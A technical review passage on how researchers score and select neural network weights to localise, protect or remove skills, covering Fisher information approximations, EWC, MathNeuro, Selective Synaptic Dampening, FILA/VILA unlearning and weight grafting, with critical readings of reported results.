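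These errors cancel if the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs. Out of a hundred such examples, 99 would have the label "yes" and one would have "no", and the average empirical contribution would be 0.0099x². This is the usual justification for the shortcut. Kunstner and colleagues accept it in principle but argue that its conditions, a correctly specified model and enough data for the model's size, are unlikely to hold in practice. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. If it gives each of the hundred training labels a probability of 0.99, the empirical average is only 0.0001x².

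High accuracy doesn't make the approximation reliable either. Kunstner and colleagues built small logistic regression problems in which the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum of the loss and with plenty of data. The models in those problems classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% in the problem where the approximation worked.

A uniform error wouldn't change the ranking, since dividing every score by 99 leaves the order the same. But the empirical Fisher changes how much each example counts relative to the others. In the table, the misclassified example counts as much as 9,801 examples that the model gets right with the same confidence. If a researcher computes the scores on arithmetic problems and the model solves most of them, the top of the ranking may still mainly reflect the weights involved in its mistakes, rather than the weights that store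 its arithmetic skill.

Kunstner and colleagues consider the name "empirical Fisher" a mistake, because an empirical estimate of the Fisher would use labels sampled from the model, not the dataset's labels. Sampling one label per example from the model gives an estimate of the true Fisher that is right on average, and it takes one gradient per example, the same as using the dataset's label.

### Confident predictions look unimportant

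Well-fitted examples pose a problem for localisation because researchers usually look for a skill that the model already performs well. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes how, when an image classifier gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the final-layer weights for that class get very small scores, although the correct answer depends on them. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces the effect to the factor p − y in the gradient and proposes dividing out its size. A small constant keeps the division stable, but examples whose gradients are much smaller than this constant again contribute almost nothing to the scores.

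Sampling labels from the model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the true Fisher in the one-weight model is p(1 − p)x², which also goes to zero as p approaches 1. The score is correct about small changes, since slightly changing the weight of a very confident model barely moves its probabilities. But it can greatly underestimate the effect of removing the weight. With x = 1, a probability of 0.99 requires a weight of about 4.6. Deleting that weight lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.683. Optimal Brain Damage predicts a rise of 0.105 with the true Fisher as the curvature, and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher.

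The effect can disable a method altogether. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the Fisher scores were close to zero once training had converged, and the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss. The paper solved this by calculating the scores earlier, at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still substantial. But its formula uses real outcomes and squares the gradient of each batch, so the scores only approximate the Fisher information, which may not have been close to zero itself.

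### Squaring before or after averaging

Training software normally returns the average gradient of a batch of examples, not the gradient of each one. Squaring that average does not give the Fisher information, which requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging. Suppose two examples give a weight gradients of +1 and −1. Squaring first gives an average of 1. Averaging first gives 0, which assigns no importance to a weight that matters to both examples.

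In general,

average of the squares = variance + square of the average

Squaring the mean gradient of a batch of b randomly chosen examples gives, on average, the gradient's variance divided by b, plus the square of its overall average. If every weight's overall average is close to zero, the shortcut shrinks all the scores by about the same factor and roughly preserves their order. Otherwise, the order can change. For example, a second weight with gradients of 0.5 and 0.5 has an average square of 0.25, so it ranks below the first weight. If we square after averaging, the second weight still scores 0.25 but now ranks above the first. Overall averages far from zero are likely in localisation because its identification datasets are narrow.

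In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) found the shortcut in two popular software libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and suspects it is the field's most widely used way to calculate Fisher information. He compared five calculations inside EWC. One benchmark was Split CIFAR-10, which divides small photographs of ten kinds of object into five tasks with two classes each. Each figure below is the average of 30 runs, using the best value of λ for that calculation.

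| Calculation of the Fisher scores | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Every possible label, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One label sampled from the model | 83.8% | 817 |
| The dataset's label (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 |
| Squared gradients of batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 |
| No protection of old tasks | 69.5% | 627 |

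van de Ven concludes that the exact calculation is substantially better and that researchers short of computing power should use fewer examples instead of a cruder formula. The second half of that advice is attractive, since 500 examples took about as long as the batch shortcut. The first half is less secure. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is 1.6 points, and the standard errors are 0.65 and 0.77, so chance could account for a fair part of it if the runs were independent. Any version was far better than none. On an easier benchmark with handwritten digits, all five reached about 99%, compared with 85.4% without protection.

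The choice of λ hides some of the difference. On the digits, the batch shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did, as expected if averaging before squaring shrinks the scores. A researcher who copies λ from another paper, but not its way of calculating the scores, could get a poor result and blame the method.

### Other scores turn out to be close relatives

Memory Aware Synapses was an attempt to avoid the loss altogether. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, reasoned that gradients of the loss are close to zero after training, while the gradients of the model's *output* need not be. Their score measures how sensitive the output is to each weight:

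Ω_i = the average over inputs of |∂‖F(x)‖² / ∂θ_i|

Here F(x) is the vector of outputs, and ‖F(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The formula uses no labels, so it works on any inputs, including those a model receives after deployment. Because it combines the outputs into one number, each input requires only one backward pass, instead of one for every output.

Benzing found that Memory Aware Synapses, like Synaptic Intelligence, is related to the square root of the Fisher information. He takes the output to be the predicted probabilities. If the model is confident, its top answer dominates the sum, and the score becomes roughly proportional to the average *absolute* gradient, whereas the Fisher is the average *squared* gradient. When gradients follow a bell curve roughly centered on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. In his experiments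 on image classifiers, the score's correlation with the square root of the Fisher was around 0.9 on shuffled digits and close to 1 on CIFAR tasks.

Synaptic Intelligence is related to the Fisher information through Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. Because noise dominates the gradients, the credit Synaptic Intelligence gives a weight for one step is roughly proportional to the squared gradient divided by √v. Added up over training, this credit behaves like v/√v, which is √v. Since v is a rough estimate of the Fisher information, the total behaves roughly like the square root of the Fisher information.

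This weakens part of the case for Memory Aware Synapses. When the outputs are probabilities, the score for the one-weight model is about 0.019|x| at p = 0.99 and keeps falling as confidence rises, so the method has the same problem with confident predictions. Benzing notes that the published code instead uses logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Logits don't level off as confidence rises, but he found that the two versions performed equally well and that the logit version was also related to the Fisher.

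Benzing knows of no clear theoretical reason for taking the square root. In EWC, it reduces the contrast between stiff and loose springs, but the effect on accuracy is apparently small. Average accuracy on his CIFAR tasks was 73.5% with the square root and 73.1% without. Taking the square root doesn't affect localisation, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. These methods largely measure the same thing, so their agreement on where a skill is located is weaker evidence than it seems. But methods whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 over all weights can still disagree about the top 1%.

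### Relative scores for unlearning: FILA and VILA

A weight can have a high Fisher score on private text simply because it matters for any English text. To correct for this, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) divides each weight's empirical Fisher on the forget set by its empirical Fisher on the retain set. Selective Synaptic Dampening, another unlearning method, also compares two sets of Fisher scores.

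Their method, FILA, uses this ratio to prepare a low-rank adapter. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, which are the only parts that training changes. Normally the product starts at zero. FILA proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the ratio for every weight in W.
2. It finds the B and A whose product best approximates W, counting errors more heavily where the ratio is high.
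3. It subtracts BA from the frozen matrix and adds it back through the adapter, so the model's behaviour is the same as before.
4. It trains only B and A to forget.

The second step is less precise than the first because Cha and colleagues give all the weights in a row of the matrix the same importance to avoid a slow search for a solution. Only the row totals of the ratios affect the adapter, so we can't learn much from FILA about whether the ratio is accurate for individual weights.

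FILA's results also depend on how the model is trained to forget. Cha and colleagues made the open model GPT-Neo 2.7B forget 32 passages and measured its perplexity on general text, which started at 10.4. Their own loss replaces each unwanted token with the most likely alternative. With that loss, perplexity rose to 22.2 with an ordinary adapter and 16.0 with FILA. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. With that method, perplexity rose to 61.1 with an ordinary adapter and 68.7 with FILA. FILA reached the forgetting target in fewer passes through the data in both cases. Cha and colleagues explain that it speeds up training, including unstable training. If FILA had isolated the weights for those 32 passages, it should have limited the damage on general text under either loss.

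Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, blame the scores. FILA treats the average squared gradient as a variance, but the two are equal only if the average gradient is zero. Over a forget set, which is also a narrow selection of data, it generally isn't. Their method, VILA, subtracts the missing term:

importance = average of g² − (average of g)²

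Kim and colleagues tested the correction on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The score is the logarithm of a p-value from comparing the result with a model that never saw those authors, so zero is best and more negative scores are worse. On Phi-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, the correction alone improved FILA's score in eight of nine combinations of loss and forget set. The average improvement ranged from 1.02 to 2.17 depending on the loss. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, the score with the gradient difference loss rose from −13.84 to −9.54, which is still far from zero.

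VILA also estimates the scores from the gradients of a small adapter instead of the whole model. This loses some of the improvement but greatly reduces computation and storage. For the same share of the data on Llama2-7B, the complete procedure took 0.36 GPU hours, compared with 9.22 for FILA and 2.08 for retraining the model on the data to be kept. Storage for the scores fell from 25 GB to 0.3 GB. On that model, with gradient difference, the forgetting score was −1.18 for VILA and −17.27 for FILA.

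The practical gains are clearer than the theory. Kim and colleagues say that Fisher information indicates importance only if the forget set has the same distribution as the full dataset. That is true of the empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's labels, but not of the true Fisher, which uses labels sampled from the model. With sampled labels, the average gradient is zero for every input from any dataset. In the one-weight example, 0.99 × (−0.01x) + 0.01 × 0.99x = 0. The violated assumption therefore comes from using the dataset's labels, and sampling labels from the model would also fix the problem.

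Because VILA subtracts the average gradient, it gives a score of zero to a weight whose gradient is 0.5 on every forget example, although every example pushes that weight in the same direction. Kim and colleagues tried the opposite, keeping only the size of the average gradient. On Phi-1.5B with gradient difference, this improved on an ordinary adapter by 1.93 on average, close to VILA's 2.06 and well above FILA's 0.63. With the loss that Cha and colleagues designed, VILA did much better than the average-only method on the largest forget set, at −0.83 compared with −6.05. Discarding the average and keeping only the average can therefore work about equally well in some settings, so a violated assumption is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

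### The approximations still work for protecting old tasks

Kunstner and colleagues criticise the empirical Fisher but don't dispute that methods using it have been successful. They suggest that it may help during training because it contains information about how noisy each gradient is. That would explain its usefulness in optimisation, but it doesn't make the scores a good measure of curvature.

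Studies of continual learning find fairly consistently that even crude importance scores help. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on altered digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps, which requires no extra calculation after training. After rescaling, these scores worked in EWC, and both they and the ordinary Fisher did significantly better than penalizing changes to every weight equally.

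These experiments test whether the scores are good enough to decide how firmly to hold each weight in place. This use tolerates some error in the scores, because λ corrects their overall scale and the network can still learn the new task by moving other weights. Localisation depends on the order of the highest-scoring weights, which none of these accuracy figures measure.

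## How are weights specific to one skill separated from weights that every skill needs?

A ranking computed on mathematics problems also includes weights that other skills need. To solve a word problem about apples, a language model has to read English, keep track of who has how many apples, do the sum and write a grammatical answer. A weight that helps with any of these tasks can score highly. That is why, in *Math Neurosurgery*, zeroing the top-ranked weights before any filtering destroyed reading comprehension and general knowledge along with mathematics.

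Scoring the weights again on other data can show which ones are needed more widely. Researchers then either remove one shortlist of weights from the other (a set difference) or divide one score by the other (a ratio).

### MathNeuro subtracts one shortlist from another

MathNeuro, the method that Christ and colleagues designed, selects weights in four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of mathematics problems and on an equally large sample of other text, and calculate every weight's Wanda score (its size times the norm of its input) for each example.
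2. Add up each weight's scores over the examples, separately for the two samples.
3. In each layer, shortlist the top K% of weights for mathematics and the top K% for the other text.
4. Select the weights that are on the mathematics shortlist but not on the other one.

In the notation of sets, the selected region is TopK_math \ TopK_other, where the backslash means "without".

MathNeuro's subtraction selects weights that matter enough for mathematics and not too much for other text, and these are not necessarily the weights that matter most for mathematics. This happens because the dataset affects a Wanda score only through the weight's input. Suppose a score of 1 is enough to make either shortlist in some layer, and one input has a total norm of 10 on mathematics and 5 on other text. A weight that reads this input makes the mathematics shortlist if its size is above 0.1 and the other shortlist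 if its size is above 0.2, so MathNeuro selects the weights between 0.1 and 0.2. It leaves out a weight of 0.3, even though that weight also scores twice as high on mathematics as on other text and contributes more to the layer's output.

### What happened when the selected weights changed

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used GSM8K and MATH, another collection of problems, for mathematics, and either RACE or MMLU for the other text. They compared the result with plain Wanda, randomly chosen weights and LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they activate on each kind of text. LAPE's results were inconsistent across models.

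In Llama 3.2 1B, with K set to 15%, removing the RACE shortlist from the mathematics shortlist left 1.84% of the model's weights, and removing the MMLU shortlist instead left 1.51%. In each comparison, most of the top weights for mathematics were also top weights for the other task.

Christ and colleagues zeroed the selected weights and tested the models on eight tasks beyond the datasets used to compute the scores. Performance collapsed on the three mathematical tasks but mostly held steady on the other five. One of those five, a dialogue test called MuTual, is uninformative. Its scores didn't fall no matter which weights the researchers removed, probably because the models were guessing from the start.

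The evidence from strengthening the weights is weaker. The gain of 4% to 17% on GSM8K is relative and amounts to 3 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 12 more correct answers on the 200 test questions. For a model that gets a third of the questions right, the standard error of a score on 200 questions is about 3.3 points. Comparing the same questions before and after the change reduces this uncertainty, but reporting the best of several thresholds and multipliers makes a lucky result more likely to be reported. Scaling random weights also helped some models.

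In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) applied MathNeuro in English, German, French and Hindi and examined which answers improved. In all four languages, scaling the weights it identified mainly corrected calculation errors and changed the reasoning little. The gains were trivial in the larger models, which already calculated well. "Mathematical reasoning" may therefore be too broad a name for what scaling these weights improves.

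They also found that zeroing the selected weights had the opposite effect in Qwen3 4B with K at 0.001%, where it raised the English GSM8K score considerably. They read the model's answers and found that it had become better at formatting them and at following the worked examples in the prompt. A GSM8K score depends on these habits as well as on mathematics, and the subtraction only excludes weights that the comparison text also needs. RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so they may not filter out weights that help a model write a long worked solution. This can't explain all of MathNeuro's results, though, because the pruned models also failed MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test.

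### The choice of K and the spread over layers

Raising K lengthens both the shortlist for mathematics and the one for other text, so a weight that MathNeuro selects at 5% may drop out at 15% because it is now on both. In Llama 3.2 1B, the damage to GSM8K performance increased until K reached 5% and then levelled off. Beyond 10%, the model began to recover some of its mathematical ability. Christ and colleagues attribute this to the larger shortlists containing more weights that all tasks share. The values of K in their main pruning results range from 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 15% for Llama 3.2 1B, and the method gives no way to predict the right value for a new model.

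For a given K, the selection is stable. When Christ and colleagues drew two random samples of at least 100 examples from the same datasets, about 95% of the selected weights were the same. This is not very surprising, since the sizes of the weights are fixed and only the average strength of each input can vary between samples. Overlap between different datasets is a harder test. One mathematics problem and one other text were enough to find weights whose removal destroyed mathematical performance, though removing them damaged other tasks more than removing weights found with 500 examples.

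The selected weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Christ and colleagues conclude that models distribute mathematics throughout their weights instead of concentrating it in a few layers. But part of this evenness comes from the third step of the method, which gives every layer the same quota of shortlisted weights, even if the layer contributes little to mathematics. The even spread therefore supports only the weaker claim that the two shortlists differ by about as much in every layer.

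There is better evidence that the skill does not depend only on a small core of the selected weights. Shomali and colleagues zeroed random samples of the selected weights in Llama 3.2 1B, drawing three different samples of each size. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights zeroed, and which weights were in the sample hardly mattered.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening uses a ratio

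Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, faced the same problem in image classifiers. They wanted a trained network to forget one class of pictures and still recognise the others. The crudest approach would be to zero every weight whose Fisher score on the forget set is above zero, but that probably includes most of the network. Their method, SSD, instead compares two Fisher scores:

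1. Calculate F_D, the weight's Fisher score on the full training data. This needs doing only once.
2. Calculate F_f, its Fisher score on the forget set.
3. Select the weight if F_f > α × F_D.
4. Multiply each selected weight by min(λF_D/F_f, 1), and leave the rest unchanged.

The constant α determines how specialised a weight must be before the method changes it, and λ determines how much of a selected weight remains. If F_D is 2, F_f is 40, α is 10 and λ is 1, the weight qualifies because 40 is more than 10 × 2. The multiplier is 2/40, so the weight shrinks to 5% of its value. The multiplier can't exceed 1, so a large λ can't make a weight grow.

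Foster and colleagues compare the forget set with all the data, rather than with the retain set, so that they can store F_D and discard the training data. If the forget set is small, the two comparisons give almost the same answer. If it is large, they don't. When the scores are averages over single examples and the forget set makes up a share s of the data,

F_D = s × F_f + (1 − s) × F_r

where F_r is the score on the retain set. The ratio F_f/F_D therefore can't be greater than 1/s. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 100. For a forget set that makes up 10%, it is 10, and a rule with α = 10 would not select a single weight.

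An earlier version of the rule set every selected weight to zero. Foster and colleagues replaced zeroing with dampening because a weight barely over the threshold should not be treated the same as one far above it. But with α = 10 and λ = 1, the rule is still nearly all-or-nothing. A weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 keeps less than 10% of it. The change would be gradual only if λ were about as large as α.

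### How well the ratio protects other abilities

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, and on a vision transformer with 85 million. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, which CIFAR-20 groups under 20 broader labels. They judged SSD against a network trained from scratch without the forget set. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy before forgetting, after SSD and, in brackets, for the retrained network. λ is 1 in every row.

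| Network and forgotten pictures | α | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Accuracy on the forgotten pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, "rocket" in CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76.3 → 74.5 (72.8) | 80.9 → 0 (0) |
| ResNet-18, "baby" in CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76.4 → 44.1 (73.1) | 72.5 → 0 (0) |
| ResNet-18, "baby" in CIFAR-100 | 20 | 76.4 → 73.0 (73.1) | 72.5 → 0 (0) |
| Vision transformer, "lamp" in CIFAR-100 | 5 | 88.8 → 89.1 (90.1) | 97.2 → 36.9 (0) |
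| ResNet-18, babies within "people" in CIFAR-20 | 10 | 82.5 → 79.3 (81.5) | 87.0 → 8.9 (80.0) |

In the first row, SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights, and the network forgot rockets with little loss elsewhere, as the method intends. A membership inference attack, which guesses whether a picture was in the training data, identified 93.4% of the rockets as training data before the change and 2.2% afterwards, close to the 1.0% for the retrained network. Fisher Forgetting, an earlier method that adds noise throughout the network according to relative importance instead of selecting a few weights, reduced accuracy on the other classes to 1.2%.

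In the last row, the method failed to separate specific weights from shared ones. A network trained without baby pictures still labels 80% of them as people, because it has learned from pictures of other people. After SSD, the network labelled only 8.9% of them as people. The method had damaged a general ability to recognise people, at least for babies, while accuracy on the remaining data fell by only about three points. Anyone judging the method by low accuracy on the forget set would have counted this as a success.

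The damage to other classes can depend heavily on α. For the "baby" class in CIFAR-100, the network lost over 32 points on the other 99 classes when α was 10, but only about three when it was 20. Foster and colleagues searched for good settings on only two classes and then applied them to the others. They also had to change α between problems, using values between 5 and 25 for the vision transformer and 50 for a network that recognises faces, where the classes are more alike.

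### Setting the threshold automatically

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measured how much the workable range of α changes. For ResNet-18, it ran from about 10 to 80 when rockets were their own class in CIFAR-100, but only from about 5 to 25 when the same pictures were part of a broader class in CIFAR-20. The choice of α therefore depends on what else the network has to distinguish, as well as on what it has to forget.

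They found that λ had little effect, except that accuracy dropped sharply at zero. This is a little puzzling, since λ = 0.1 with α = 10 already shrinks every selected weight to less than 1% of its value. In any case, they fixed λ at 1 and calculated α from the size of the forget set. Their adaptive variant ranks the weights by F_f/F_D and sets α at percentile p of these ratios, where

p = 100 − log(1 + 100 × the forget set's share of the data)

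The ratio in the published formula for α is inverted, which would contradict the selection rule. With the ratio corrected and a natural logarithm, forgetting 1% of the data selects the top 0.7% of weights, and forgetting 10% selects the top 2.4%. The formula therefore fixes the size of the region in advance. It rests on assumptions about how networks memorise rare examples, and Schoepf and colleagues support it with experiments but offer no guarantee.

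With the adaptive threshold, forgetting the "baby" class left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged, at 76.1%. But results got worse when babies were a subclass of people. ResNet-18 no longer recognised any babies as people, and the vision transformer recognised 40.7%, compared with 93.2% after retraining and 94.1% with the original SSD settings.

The same difficulty arises with larger forget sets. Schoepf and colleagues also trained small networks to predict delivery delays from records, some deliberately mislabeled, and then made the networks forget the mislabeled ones. In the largest network, forgetting raised test accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1% when 2.5% of the records were mislabeled, but lowered it from 86.6% to 82.5% when 10% were. Forgetting more records required more changes to the network, and the method includes no further training to repair the damage.

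Another weakness of the original results is that Foster and colleagues report no variation for most tasks, because SSD gives the same answer each time it starts from the same network. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, started from 75 separately trained ResNet-18 networks and corrected a fault in the published SSD code that had biased the importance scores. When the corrected method removed whole classes, the average variance between networks corresponded to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on the retained data and 21 on the forget set. Some of this variation may come from keeping the values of α and λ that Foster and colleagues had chosen with the faulty code. A variant that calculates importance without the loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points on the retained data.

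Those default values are nevertheless still in use. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses SSD with a tenfold threshold and λ = 1 as a baseline for forgetting a single record.

### A weight that serves both skills

The two remedies treat shared weights differently. Suppose five weights have the scores below, and each shortlist includes the weights that score above 10. The set difference zeroes the weights it selects, and the ratio rule uses α = 10 and λ = 1.

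| Score on the skill | Score on general data | Set difference | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | Zeroes it | Shrinks it to 5% |
| 40 | 30 | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| 400 | 20 | Leaves it alone | Shrinks it to 5% |
| 11 | 9 | Zeroes it | Leaves it alone |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | Leaves it alone | Shrinks it to 2.5% |

Both rules give the same result for a clear specialist and for a weight that matters about equally for everything. They differ on the weight that scores 400 for the skill and 20 in general. The set difference keeps this weight because it is on the general shortlist, regardless of its score for the skill. This is safer for other abilities but may leave an important part of the skill in place. The ratio rule removes most of the weight because it is 20 times more important for the skill than in general. This does more to remove the skill but puts other abilities at more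 risk, because the weight's general score is ten times that of the specialist in the first row.

The set difference can misclassify weights that score near the cut-off. The weight with scores of 11 and 9 is hardly specialised, yet it counts as specific to the skill because it narrowly made one list and narrowly missed the other. The ratio rule avoids this mistake but can select weights that matter very little for anything, like the last one in the table. When both scores are close to zero, a small error in the lower one can change the ratio enormously.

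The choice between the two rules also depends on the importance score. Dividing a weight's Wanda score on one dataset by its score on another cancels the weight's size and leaves only the ratio of its input norms. Weights that share an input get the same ratio, so the ratio can select whole inputs but not individual weights. Fisher scores don't have this limitation, because the gradients also depend on how the rest of the network uses each weight's output.

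A weight is a single number, so neither rule can remove its contribution to one skill and keep its contribution to another. A rule can only set how far the weight moves. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets this distance without a cut-off. Task arithmetic measures how fine-tuning on the forget set changes each weight, then moves the original weight in the opposite direction. The per-parameter version scales this movement by comparing the weight's gradients on the retain and forget sets. A weight that matters more for the forget set moves more than half the full distance, and any other weight moves half or less. Shared weights still move, so the other skill may still be weakened, but a small difference in scores no longer determines whether a weight is kept intact or removed.

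## Can the weights behind a skill be found by optimisation instead of scoring?

Scoring methods rate each weight separately, so the top-rated weights may not work well as a set. Researchers can instead use gradient descent to search directly for a small group of changes that together add a skill to a model or remove it. Grafting adds a skill by copying fine-tuned values into the original model, while SCALPEL removes one.

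### Grafting searches for a mask

Panigrahi and colleagues start with two versions of a model, the pre-trained weights θ_pre and the fine-tuned weights θ_ft. A mask γ contains a 1 for every weight in the region and a 0 for every other weight. The grafted model is

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The goal is a mask with very few 1s whose grafted model still does well on the task. There are far too many possible masks to try them all, so the search works as follows:

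1. Rank the weights by how far fine-tuning moved them, |θ_ft − θ_pre|. The top 0.001% form the starting mask, γ_base.
2. Give every weight an adjustable number S_i. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the weight's mask entry departs from the starting mask: γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S).
3. Begin with σ(S) close to zero and take 100 gradient steps that lower the task loss by changing only S.

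Stopping after so few steps keeps the mask close to its starting point, and therefore small.

The first step of the search uses the same kind of information as a score. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to mask entry i is g_i × (θ_ft,i − θ_pre,i), which is first-order saliency with the fine-tuning change in place of the whole weight. Later steps recompute the gradient with the rest of the mask in place, so the search gains little by adding a weight that duplicates one already in the region.

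### How much of the skill the graft carries

Panigrahi and colleagues tested 13 language tasks. In RoBERTa-base, the regions that recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy each contained fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01% of the model. With 4,096 training examples per class, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. With 64 examples per class, three tasks fell slightly short of the 95% mark. For GPT-2, the region had to be larger, at 0.05% of the weights.

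The 95% figure slightly overstates the result because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On the question-and-answer task described earlier, the graft kept 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy but only 91% of the gain over guessing, which would score about 50%.

Regions of the same size did much worse when Panigrahi and colleagues chose the weights at random or took the ones that had moved furthest. How far a weight moved is therefore a poor guide to how much the movement mattered, although many of the most-moved weights stayed in the final region.

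One objection is that the search may create the skill instead of finding it, since it adjusts one number per weight to lower the task loss. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) improves a language model by learning a mask over its frozen fine-tuned weights, so choosing weights can be a form of training. For grafting, there is some evidence against this objection. On the question-and-answer task, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer 88.9% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree about 76% of the time. Part of the difference arises because some questions are harder for any model, but the graft does seem to reproduce much of what fine-tuning learned.

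The method can't find weights that fine-tuning never changed, such as weight d in the four-weight toy model. It also can't locate arithmetic that a model learned in pre-training, because it needs a version of that model from before the skill was learned.

### Do different tasks use different weights?

Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets together and searched for a region for each dataset, this time starting from an empty mask. The regions barely overlapped. Related tasks, such as two that classify reviews as positive or negative, shared somewhat more weights than unrelated ones.

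Tiny regions would rarely overlap by chance, so the lack of overlap alone doesn't show that the skills are separate. The effects of grafting the regions are better evidence. Grafting one task's region improved that task and a few similar ones, but not the rest. Combining the regions for a group of tasks kept around 70% of the accuracy gains for that group, even though the regions hadn't been optimised to work together.

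The separation may not hold in every part of a model. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) compared masks for three fine-tuned language models. In the first layer's attention query and key matrices, all three masks selected nearly the same, very sparse set of input features.

### The optimiser changes the location

All but one of these RoBERTa results come from models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When Panigrahi and colleagues instead used AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm and a standard choice for language models, they found no sparse region that performed well on either of the two tasks they tested. Sparse regions reappeared when they added an L1 penalty to fine-tuning. The penalty, equal to 0.001 times the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights, tended to eliminate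 small, unnecessary changes.

This is probably because Adam scales each weight's steps, so weights with tiny gradients move almost as far as the others and the improvement is spread over many small changes. The exception is a model trained with AdamW on several tasks together, which had sparse regions even without the penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that training a model to do well on several tasks encourages separation between the tasks within it.

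The optimiser has a similar effect in more recent models. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.5% over six mathematics tests with AdamW and 70.0% with SGD, but AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD only 0.01%, ignoring changes smaller than 0.00001. An optimiser that scales steps as Adam does but has no momentum (a running average of past gradients) changed 13.5%, while SGD with momentum changed 0.01%. The scaling therefore seems to cause the additional changes, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it does so by enlarging updates that would otherwise be lost when the computer rounds the new weight.

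These figures count all the weights that moved during training, whether or not they needed to, so they aren't sizes of grafting regions. But they do show that two models can have equal scores even when training changed very different sets of weights.

Restricting which weights can change also changes where the skill is stored. BitFit trains only the biases, constants that a network adds to the outputs of its matrices. It reached 87.8% on the question-and-answer task, nearly as good as full fine-tuning. Yet when Panigrahi and colleagues copied only the biases from a *fully* fine-tuned model, the graft worked poorly. The biases can hold the skill, but ordinary fine-tuning puts it elsewhere. A grafting region therefore shows only where one training run stored the skill.

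### Searching for what can be removed

A search for weights to remove doesn't need an earlier version of the model, so it can be used on knowledge from pre-training. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, learned masks that delete small sets of facts from GPT-2 models, such as the fact that a café is a restaurant. Their loss pushed the model towards a uniform guess on the chosen facts, kept its predictions on other facts and ordinary text close to the original model's, and penalised masks that removed many weights. For facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, zeroing about 1.4% of the weights raised perplexity by 591 on the chosen facts and hardly changed it on the others. Zeroing the same number of random weights raised it by 24 on the chosen facts and 15 on the others.

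*SCALPEL* replaces deletion with a learned edit. It adds a low-rank adapter, as FILA does, to each matrix in the attention and MLP blocks:

ΔW = (α/r) × BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the scale. With r = 2, the adapter for a matrix with 2,048 inputs and outputs has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the matrix itself. Training lowers

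log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

on the target task. For the French word for "cat", for instance, it reduces the lead of "chat" over "chien". Other terms in the loss penalise the adapter's output on ordinary text and the size of the numbers in A and B.

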